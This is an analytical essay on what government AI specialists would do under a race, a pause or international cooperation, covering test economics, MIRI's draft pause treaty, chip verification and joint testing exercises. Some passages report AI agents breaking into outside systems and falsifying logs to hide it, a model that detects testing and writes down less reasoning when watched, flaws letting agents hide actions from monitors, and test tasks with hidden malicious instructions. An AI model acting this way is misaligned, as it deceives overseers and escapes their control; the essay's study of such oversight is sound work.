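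If the test catches fewer than about 60% of dangerous models and its false alarm rate stays the same, it is worth nothing, because the minister does better to ignore it and restrict every model. The catch rate would fall if a model behaved well when it detected a test, or if the tester failed to draw out the model's full ability.

A good test is also worth nothing if ministers ignore its result. A minister who would restrict the model whatever the test showed faces an expected loss of 9 with or without the experts, and one who would release it regardless faces 20. Most governments today are closer to releasing by default. If such a government began to follow the test, its expected loss would fall by 15.1, but 11 of that would come from being willing to restrict models at all and only 4.1 from the test's information. British and American testers have no power to restrict anything, so for now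 their work is valuable mostly for the fixes that developers agree to make.

### Useful in every future, or useful on average?

Suppose next that a pause, a race and cooperation are equally likely, and that the test saves 4.1 in each. But in the race, the expertise also does some harm, *h*, perhaps by helping a state build better weapons or its companies build more capable models. The table gives the net value of the expertise for several values of *h*.

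| Harm in a race (*h*) | Pause | Cooperation | Race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −1.9 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −10.9 | −0.9 |

Once *h* exceeds 4.1, the expertise fails to help in at least one future. It still helps on average until *h* reaches 12.3, because the average benefit is (4.1 + 4.1 + 4.1 − *h*) ÷ 3.

People often confuse the claim that expertise helps in every future with the claim that it helps on average. People can support the first kind of expertise however likely they think a race is, but if expertise helps only on average, their forecasts matter a great deal. With a probability *q* of a race, the break-even harm is 4.1 ÷ *q*. Two people could therefore agree about everything the experts do, including that the harm is 6, and still disagree about whether to hire them. Someone who puts the chance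 of a race at one in three should accept that harm, but someone who puts it at 80% should not, since their limit is about 5.1.

Winter and Bullock's own claim falls between these. They promise good results in "a wide variety of futures" and give two examples. In one, which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts, the US government takes over AI development in a crash project like the one that built the atomic bomb. In the other, which the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin hopes for, development stays decentralised and favours defensive technologies. Better-informed officials would run the government project more competently. They would also make Buterin's future more likely, because a government with other good options has less reason to seize control in a panic.

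Neither of these futures is a pause. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier development would be bad policy, but they argue that its supporters should still back the programme because such a treaty has no realistic chance in the near future. Bullock also calls the programme better than the status quo under most worldviews, which is a weaker claim than calling it the best available policy.

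A supporter of a pause could fairly reply that waiting closes some options too. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh argues that delay makes any US-China agreement harder to verify, because the world accumulates more AI chips and China makes more of its own. On that view, a government that builds capacity while AI development continues is gradually losing the option to pause. This is a stronger objection to Winter and Bullock's advice against early regulation than to in-house expertise, which a government could build while it regulated.

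### Is any goal clearly good?

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was difficult to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but less specific than a particular project. People who had studied the subject for years disagreed about basic questions, such as whether faster AI progress made a catastrophe more or less likely. Without an answer to that, it is hard to say whether a given policy helps.

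One participant in the discussion that followed thought Muehlhauser was too pessimistic and proposed equipping key decision-makers to choose wisely when the time came, but added that a "smart" government would also need good incentives and the space to act. The point came from a model used in international development, in which people change their behaviour only when they have the capability, the opportunity and the motivation. In-house expertise supplies the capability. A minister who has excellent advice but lacks the legal power to act on it, or fears the political consequences of doing so, is in the same position as the minister above who ignores the test.

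Muehlhauser answered that there was no consensus even on goals of this kind, though some of the sceptics worried less that better-informed government would do harm than that it would make little difference. Answering the worry about harm requires evidence that *h* is small, while answering the worry about making little difference requires evidence that governments act on what their experts tell them.

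By 2023 Muehlhauser thought much had changed, and his position had shifted somewhat. *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* lists a dozen goals that he tentatively favoured, though he warned that any of them might do more harm than good. (He was on Anthropic's board at the time, and disclosed this.) In-house expertise is not on the list, but several items would be hard to carry out without it, including licences for frontier developers, mandatory testing and incident reporting. Someone in government has to decide, for example, whether an applicant deserves a licence. So expertise could be worth having even if one doubts its value as a goal in itself, provided that at least one of the policies that depend on it is good.

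A survey might have shown how widely specialists shared his doubts. The think tank Rethink Priorities ran one, commissioned by Open Philanthropy and described in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. It sent the survey to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses (47%). Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals and suggested others. They also described their overall plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe and predicted when transformative AI would arrive.

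Rethink Priorities offers a summary of the results on request but gives none in its public announcement, so the survey adds nothing to the public evidence about whether in-house expertise is a good goal. Even if the results were public, they would be limited evidence. The organisers chose people knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, which gives great weight to the distant future, and surveyed them before ChatGPT was released and before any of today's institutes existed. Respondents could also be wrong about which goals deserve funding.

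### What else could the money and the people do?

Winter and Bullock say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open. They reason that even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting money, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost many times over.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want Congress to give the US center at least $84 million a year, with 184 staff as an earlier proposal recommended. If each year's budget had a 5% chance of doing any good, as in Winter and Bullock's example, it would break even with a benefit of about $1.7 billion, which is very little compared with an industrial revolution. But almost any plausible AI policy passes this test, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. The test also leaves out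 the chance that a policy does harm. Winter and Bullock warn governments about counterproductive measures, but the 95% and 5% in their example cover only waste and success.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress use a more demanding standard. They ask, among other things, that a policy have low costs or clear benefits even if the risk it addresses proves unlikely, and that it not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. A testing center with no power to punish anyone does well on both criteria. The proposed annual budget of $84 million would still be more than eight times the center's $10 million appropriation, though it is small by industry standards. Bullock mentions that Meta has offered individual AI researchers pay packages of $1 billion or more, and $1 billion is about twelve times the proposed budget.

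Suitable people are harder to find than money, and when UK AISI recruits senior staff, any safety research they would have done at their previous employers is lost. Marsh expects the pool of suitable people to remain small and warns against putting them in narrow posts under managers who know little about AI. This scarcity is a reason not to move large numbers of researchers into the state to do what METR or a university could do just as well. It is only a weak reason not to hire a few dozen specialists whose work depends on classified knowledge.

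### When expertise changes the future

The calculation with three futures used fixed probabilities. But a government that understands frontier AI may choose differently, so its expertise could change how likely each future is. This effect could easily outweigh the direct value of testing. Suppose that a race is worse than either alternative by 100 on the same scale. Expertise that made a race 4.1 percentage points more likely would then cancel the whole benefit of the test, while expertise that made a race less likely by the same amount would double it.

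Marsh thinks the shift would be favourable. He sorts the possible futures into four plans. In Plan A, states agree to slow down and verify one another's compliance. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead over China and uses it for safety research. In Plan C, a company that is somewhat concerned about safety leads the race, and in Plan D, the leading company is unconcerned. He regards C and D as the most likely and the most dangerous. He expects technical and strategic expertise to move the US toward A or B, because officials who understand what the companies are trying to build will want to do something about it.

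That may be right, but it is uncertain what they would want to do. Plan B is a race run by a government instead of companies, and Marsh calls its dynamics "pretty terrible" compared with a deal. Officials who learn that AI could decide the balance of power might conclude they need to win. Whether expertise helps then depends on how often it leads to Plan A rather than Plan B, and on whether Marsh is right that even Plan B is safer than leaving matters to the companies. His argument should alarm anyone who thinks state-led races are the most dangerous of all.

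Marsh concedes that more talent in the federal government could do net harm, since it might help bad regulation pass or help the executive concentrate power over the AI industry. He considers this a minor point because the US is "fairly coup-resistant" and because he thinks much of the danger comes from company leaders acting secretly. The first reason is a large assumption, and he addresses it only briefly.

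Winter and Bullock answer a similar objection, that regulators who are given a tool will look for reasons to use it. They rely on oversight by elected bodies, and they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could turn such powers against its critics. They also argue that a team that is very good at testing models is unlikely to add much to a state's power over its own citizens. This last argument is more convincing than Marsh's reply, because it concerns what testers do and doesn't require trusting a particular constitution. But it doesn't address competition between states, where knowing exactly what a model can do in a cyberattack also helps an attacker.

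### Governments that barely use AI

Another reason to start early is that most public bodies are adopting AI more slowly than companies, because of old computer systems, slow procurement and a shortage of technical staff. If AI lets companies do more and work faster, officials who still work by hand will fall further behind and may eventually be unable to oversee the industry. Testing already depends partly on automation, because UK AISI sends thousands of prompts to a single model, more than a team could type by hand.

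A department that avoids AI for years may end up adopting it in a crisis, with little time to test what it buys. It will also have less bargaining power if by then only a few companies sell the best systems. Gradual adoption lets officials find out where the tools fail while the stakes are still low.

Adopting AI also carries risks for a regulator. An office that relies on a company's model to read that company's safety reports gives the company a way to influence its judgment, and heavy use of AI by one state may prompt others to hurry. In-house specialists can help with both problems. They can tell a department which tasks a model does reliably, test it before the department depends on it, and keep a second supplier's model available to check the first. A government that buys AI systems before hiring specialists has to rely on the sellers' claims about what those systems can do.

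## What would government experts do in a pause?

A government that wanted to pause frontier AI would face four technical decisions: when to start the pause, which activities it covers, whether those activities have stopped, and when they may resume. Each decision needs different evidence, and the people who test models today could assess only some of it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, has published unusually detailed plans for a pause. Its staff expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour a worldwide halt that could last decades. They argue that even people who reject a halt should want an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt if leaders decide to. That ability would depend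 partly on in-house expertise.

### When to stop

To decide when to pause, governments would look at test results, incident reports and signs that AI systems are doing more of the work of AI research. Evaluators and specialists in cyberattack or biology can already interpret most of this evidence. Forecasting is harder, and the decision depends on it. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues that governments must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as further training. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February 2026, that length would grow almost sixfold during a year of negotiation.

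Stopping too early also does harm, and Barnett and Scher don't say how many false alarms a government should accept to avoid missing a real danger. One approach is to weigh the two losses, as in the earlier example of the minister. Restricting a harmless model caused a loss of 10 and releasing a dangerous one caused a loss of 200, so restriction makes sense when the chance of danger, *p*, satisfies 200*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or is above about 5%. Halting all frontier training would cause a much larger loss than restricting one model. If that loss were 100, the chance of danger would have to exceed one in three.

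Experts can estimate *p*, but ministers have to weigh the consequences, so two governments could accept the same technical assessment and still disagree about stopping. Scher and colleagues count human extinction among the possible consequences, so they consider a 10% chance more than enough reason to stop.

### What has to stop

The MIRI draft sorts training runs by how many arithmetic operations they use.

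| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report with all code and data; approved techniques only; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Ban |

The ban on new models starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act, as adopted, presumed systemic risk. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ban's threshold. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

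In the middle band, an inspector has to read training code and recognise a technique that is not on the approved list. An official who can't do this has to rely on the company's description of its own work. The draft also allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, so someone has to notice when a developer presents general-purpose training as medical research.

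Limits based on computing power weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running efficiently, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. The table shows what would happen to that safeguard if the trend continued.

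| Years into the halt | Operations for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | Largest cluster that would still need two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 of a chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 of a chip |

By the third year, inspectors would have to monitor single chips. Soon after the fourth year, the training run would fall below 10^22 operations, so nobody would have to report it.

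This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. A ban on research into better algorithms should slow the decline, but one discovery can use up years of the safety margin. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Enforcing the ban requires people who can tell whether a research project would reduce the computation needed for frontier training or only improve a narrow application, and researchers will often disagree about that.

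The draft says less about how people use existing models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that models could speed up AI research much, so they concentrated on training. That assumption is much less plausible now. UK AISI's letter to Burnham was about AI's growing part in such research. A pause agreed now would probably have to cover some uses of existing models, which would be much harder to verify than a ban on training, according to the draft's commentary.

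### How to check that it has stopped

Verification starts with finding the chips. Under the draft, each state must locate and declare its clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, within 120 days, then update the register at least every 90 days. At home, a government can examine distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and compel owners to report. Abroad, it depends more on satellite images, signs of heavy power use and other intelligence. Supply-chain analysts can also compare the number of chips declared with the number made, which is feasible because a few companies dominate production.

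Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A banned training run could use a number of chips in that uncertain range. A run's total operations are roughly the number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of running time. On their assumptions, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 400 of them would reach 10^24 operations in about a month.

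The next step is to check what the declared chips are doing. The draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors that measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare the jobs they run, and inspectors could repeat a job to see whether the declaration was true. Training needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, so slow cables can let a data centre serve customers while making large-scale training impractical.

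Interpreting these signals takes expertise. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and from outside this looks like ordinary use of the model. An inspector who doesn't know this could miss a banned training run, or shut down a lawful service because its traffic looked unusual. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off and lets inspectors confirm that they stay off.

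To find undeclared work, states would use intelligence, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. The draft's commentary estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group, and former colleagues might notice the recruits' absence. Specialists would help interpret tips. A whistleblower's report that a laboratory is "fine-tuning a model" could describe a lawful job or a banned one, so a specialist would ask which model was used, how many chips the job took and how long it ran.

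Besides its model testers, a government would need data-centre engineers, chip specialists and intelligence analysts for this work, probably in large numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At that rate, a country with 100 declared computing sites would need 200 inspectors, about twice UK AISI's technical staff. The testers' skills would transfer best to the decisions about stopping and resuming, and to reading training code.

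The draft also lets only American and Chinese inspectors approve training runs. Britain has the largest of the three main testing teams, but it would have no veto unless it joined the agreement's governing council. Its experts would mostly search for chips in Britain and advise ministers on whether to trust what the Americans and Chinese reported.

### Could rivals trust the result?

Jeremie Harris doubts that government experts could verify a pause today. He co-founded Gladstone AI, which published a US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk in 2024. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris predicts that a deadly AI incident will bring Trump and Xi together to negotiate. The US would then have to make sure that China had paused, and Harris says the technology to confirm this with confidence does not yet exist.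 He also considers a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it.

Scher and colleagues concede part of this. They expect that chip owners could get around current remote monitoring, and they estimate that secure versions are two to five years away. Until then, they would rely on people at the site and on switching chips off, since checking that a machine is off requires no new technology. But this works only at sites that inspectors know about and can enter. Better experts would help a state find hidden clusters, but they couldn't make Beijing or Washington admit the other's inspectors.

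A stricter halt is also harder to verify. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday argue that going significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that an evader would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else. That many chips would be far easier to detect than 400 running for a month. Harris's doubts therefore apply much more strongly to MIRI's low limit than to a pause at today's frontier, although more efficient algorithms would eventually undermine that pause too.

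A group including Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday proposed a "hardwired pause" in October 2026. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips could be built to run only approved models. Government experts would then spend less time watching data centres and more time checking that chip designs can't be used for training and deciding which models to approve. They would still need to monitor the old chips until those were retired. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. No state has tried it, and according to Nautilus the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

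### The company pauses of 2026

The nearest real examples are partial pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents at both companies had broken into outside systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

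The two-week pause applied to models "intended for deployment", but the model behind the July break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A law with the same wording would have exempted that model. OpenAI restricted research models separately. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume.

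OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, but the company did not disclose this until 23 October. Anyone relying on its public statements could have believed for three weeks that the pause was still in force.

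Anthropic announced its own pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

Companies made these decisions, and no government had a reliable way to check them. The voluntary agreements behind British and American testing give officials no right to enter a data centre or demand its computing records. The EU could already demand documents, but the AI Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market, so it is uncertain how far they cover a research model that never leaves the company. According to Nautilus, OpenAI trained Astra in Texas, so European officials would also have had no local site to inspect.

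A partial pause is also harder to verify than a complete one. OpenAI's data centres were still serving customers and running smaller jobs, so power readings alone would have shown little. An official would have needed the records of individual jobs, someone able to understand them, and permission to question staff. The government could not have recruited a team to do this in eleven days, so the team would have had to exist already.

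### When to resume

OpenAI justified resuming training in October on security grounds. It set teams of AI agents to escape from its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. A security engineer in government could have asked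 to test the repairs before training restarted.

MIRI's standard for ending a global halt is much higher. Barnett and Scher want "justified confidence" that further development will not cause a catastrophe, and they accept that this could take decades or even centuries. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that include a long record of success in alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and established agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. Nobody can yet turn those conditions into a list of tests. Government experts would have to judge an unfinished science, so they would need their own alignment researchers.

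The most capable models may also make safety tests less reliable. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

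When the evidence is this uncertain, whether training restarts depends on the burden of proof. If training restarts unless government experts show that it is dangerous, it will restart when they can't tell. If it stays stopped until they are satisfied that it is safe, the same uncertainty prolongs the pause, perhaps indefinitely. Governments would do better to choose the rule before a pause begins, because each week of a pause costs the companies money and gives them more reason to press for the more lenient rule.

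A long halt would also have to survive changes of government. Barnett and Scher say it must be more durable than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the US abandoned three years later. The experts would have to keep their skills for decades with no new frontier models to study. The draft treaty partly provides for this, because inspectors would continue evaluating models trained in the permitted middle band. They would also learn from this work how quickly algorithms were improving.

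### Would experts talk ministers out of a pause?

Supporters of a pause might reasonably worry that a testing institute will make one less likely. Each time a company builds a new model, the testers find flaws, the company fixes them, and the minister can tell parliament that experts have checked the model. Published accounts of government testing give this worry some support, since they describe repaired safeguards but no abandoned releases.

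In the earlier example, the test made restrictions rarer because the minister would otherwise have restricted every model. For a minister who allows releases by default, as most governments now do, the same test raises the share of restricted models from zero to 17%. Experts therefore now have more opportunity to cause a stop than to prevent one. This could reverse after a disaster, when frightened ministers might be ready to halt everything until their own experts told them it was unnecessary.

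Government experts sometimes warn leaders rather than reassure them, as UK AISI did with Burnham. He responded with much less than a pause, so it is still unproven that experts can bring one about. But the companies, his main other source of advice, have a stronger motive than the experts to tell him that the risks are under control.

A government can reduce the risk of false reassurance by requiring its testers to report what they could not establish, and by publishing in advance which findings would lead it to stop. Under such a rule, a minister whose testers reported that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe could not have presented their work as evidence that it was.

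## What would government experts do under international cooperation?

Under international cooperation, a government's experts have to convince foreign officials as well as their own ministers. They produce test results that other states will accept, agree with foreign counterparts on how to measure models, and tell negotiators which promises could be checked. Allied institutes have worked together on testing and measurement since 2024, but the experts' role in negotiations is much harder to see.

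A foreign government has good reason to distrust a test score published without details, because the publishing country may be protecting its own companies or trying to hold back foreign ones. Specialists can make the result more believable by stating which version of the model they tested, with which tools and how many attempts. They can also share records of what the model did so that others can score them again, though the receiving government needs people who can do this.

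### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members were institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China was not a founding member. The launch followed a statement of intent at the Seoul summit that May.

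In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names the UK as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlights the removal of "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to measure it, so the narrower name may help hold the group together. Members have since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation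 best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

Joint testing exercises are the network's most concrete work. In the pilot, members ran one model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. According to NIST, they documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

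### One exercise in nine languages

The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led on cyberattacks. The paper identifies the models only by letter.

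To test agents for fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks told the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport, and it passed if it refused. Others gave it a harmless job but hid a malicious instruction in a file it had to read, and it passed if it ignored that instruction. In others the request was incomplete, for example because two possible recipients had the same name, and the agent had to ask for clarification or finish the job safely. All its tools were simulated, so its mistakes could not affect real people.

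Singapore ran the tests and sent the records to the other institutes, whose staff marked them by hand. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's marking of the English results. Two other AI models marked the same records, but Singapore kept their verdicts off the main marking sheet to avoid influencing the human markers.

Model A, a large model with closed weights (its developer does not release the underlying files), passed 46% of tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. Model B, which is smaller and has open weights, averaged 23%. These pass rates reflect both safety and competence, so 46% is not the share of occasions on which Model A is safe. An agent could also fail a harmless task because it was unable to carry it out, which happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

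Institutes could easily report different results for the same model. The larger of the two marking models disagreed with human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than people. A marking model that disagreed with people on 25% of tasks, and was more lenient in four-fifths of those cases, would turn a pass rate of 46% into 61%. Human markers also disagreed with one another about the same record, and some answered "not applicable" much more readily than others. Even with perfect marking, a pass rate measured on 156 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

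UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests, which produced a larger gap. Model E solved 67.5% of tasks in Intercode, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and 10.5% in Cybench, another such set. Two honest institutes could therefore publish very different accounts of the same model if one used only Intercode and the other only Cybench. Seah and colleagues found that the choice of set affected success more than any other variable they examined.

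Smaller testing choices affected some models more than others. Model E did worse when testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes output more random, above 0.85, while Model F was much less sensitive to the change. The number of attempts also mattered, because Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks.

A common method can settle many of these choices, but it needs regular revision. Both models in the cyber tests stopped gaining much from extra tokens before reaching one million. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving near 100 million tokens on UK AISI's much longer simulated attack. If the network had adopted one million tokens as its standard, members would have agreed with one another but badly underestimated the newer model.

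### What Britain and America gain from testing together

In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed in December by a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. By 2025 they were dividing some of the work. At OpenAI, the American institute examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, while the British institute focused on biological misuse.

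Britain gained a partner inside the government that has jurisdiction over these companies. The Americans gained results from a larger team, and each could use the other's work to check its own. How much a second test is worth depends on whether it makes different mistakes. In the earlier example of the minister, one test with an 80% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate left an expected loss of 4.9. If an ally adds an equally good test whose errors are independent, and the minister restricts any model that either test flags, the figures change as follows:

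| | One test | Two independent tests | Two tests with identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Harmless models flagged | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Expected loss | 4.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

An ally that loses its partner's independent test therefore loses 2.4 on this scale, more than half the value of its own test. But if both institutes use the same method and make the same errors, the second test adds nothing. Common methods make results comparable but somewhat less independent, so allies would do well to share a core set of tests and keep some of their own.

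When a partner stops publishing, its allies can't tell whether it found nothing or stopped looking. The US helped found the network, but Seah and colleagues don't list it among the participants in the third exercise, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) doesn't list it for the second. Yet the third exercise used a version of Cybench, and agents to run on it, that the American center had built and published. Allies can keep using published code after a partner leaves, but someone has to maintain it as models change.

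Lost staff can be harder to replace than lost publications. Canada or Japan would find it harder than Britain to do without American specialists, because Britain has nuclear weapons and so has its own secret knowledge for judging some of the most dangerous answers from AI models.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China have no comparable record of testing together. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, as reported by the state-run Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents and a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, according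 to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, within that deadline. It remains unconfirmed whether the dialogue held its own session or technical staff took part. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two sides would advance the dialogue there and share best practices for testing advanced models, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. Afterwards he stressed a different result, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account included a general promise of more cooperation on AI.

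The military understanding shows why negotiators need technical advice. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. From outside, a strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that software launched alone. Even a genuine record of approval might show only that the officer pressed a button a second after the machine recommended the strike. A specialist could suggest that each side demonstrate its approval procedure in a military exercise, but would have to warn the negotiators that officers might not follow it in a war.

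The incident channel is a more practical starting point. The two governments announced it without defining which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing institutes. He thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into computer systems in either country.

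Specialists on both sides would have to establish whether an intrusion was an accident, whether it was still going on and how to stop it. That can be difficult even with the company's help. In the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. An American official who sent Beijing such logs as proof of an accident might unknowingly send false evidence, and a Chinese official without expert help couldn't detect the error or confidently rule out deception.

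### What four regimes would ask of national experts

Different proposals for governing AI would require rather different experts. The proposals range from separate national laws to a worldwide inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

| Regime | Main work of national experts | Who reaches the official finding | Least a small state could manage with |
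|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Read companies' documents, test models, support orders and fines | Each regulator | A testing budget and a few good readers, or an office shared with neighbours |
| Inspection agency | Prepare declarations, assist inspectors, supply staff and laboratories, check conclusions | The agency | People who can prepare declarations and read inspection reports |
| Non-proliferation treaty | Control exports, trace chips and stolen model files, investigate suspected cheating | Member states, perhaps with an agency's help | Licensing staff and a trusted source of analysis |
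| Allied partnership | Test together, share warnings, re-mark one another's results | Each ally for itself | One useful speciality, such as a language |

States would still need their own experts if an international agency inspected AI. Under IAEA safeguards, states account for their own nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts. The IAEA also sends some of its samples to laboratories in member states. AI inspectors would have a harder job. Two competent laboratories can measure uranium enrichment and agree on the result, but two reasonable tests of the same general skill gave Model E scores of 67.5% and 10.5%. States would need to agree on test methods before an inspector's findings could settle a dispute.

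A non-proliferation treaty would depend less on model testers. The nuclear treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, and the other members promise not to acquire the weapons. An AI version might leave frontier models to the US and China, while other members gave them up in return for access or security. Enforcement would then mostly mean watching who acquired chips and who stole or copied the files that make up a trained model. Checking inventories would detect much less theft than it does with uranium, because a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place.

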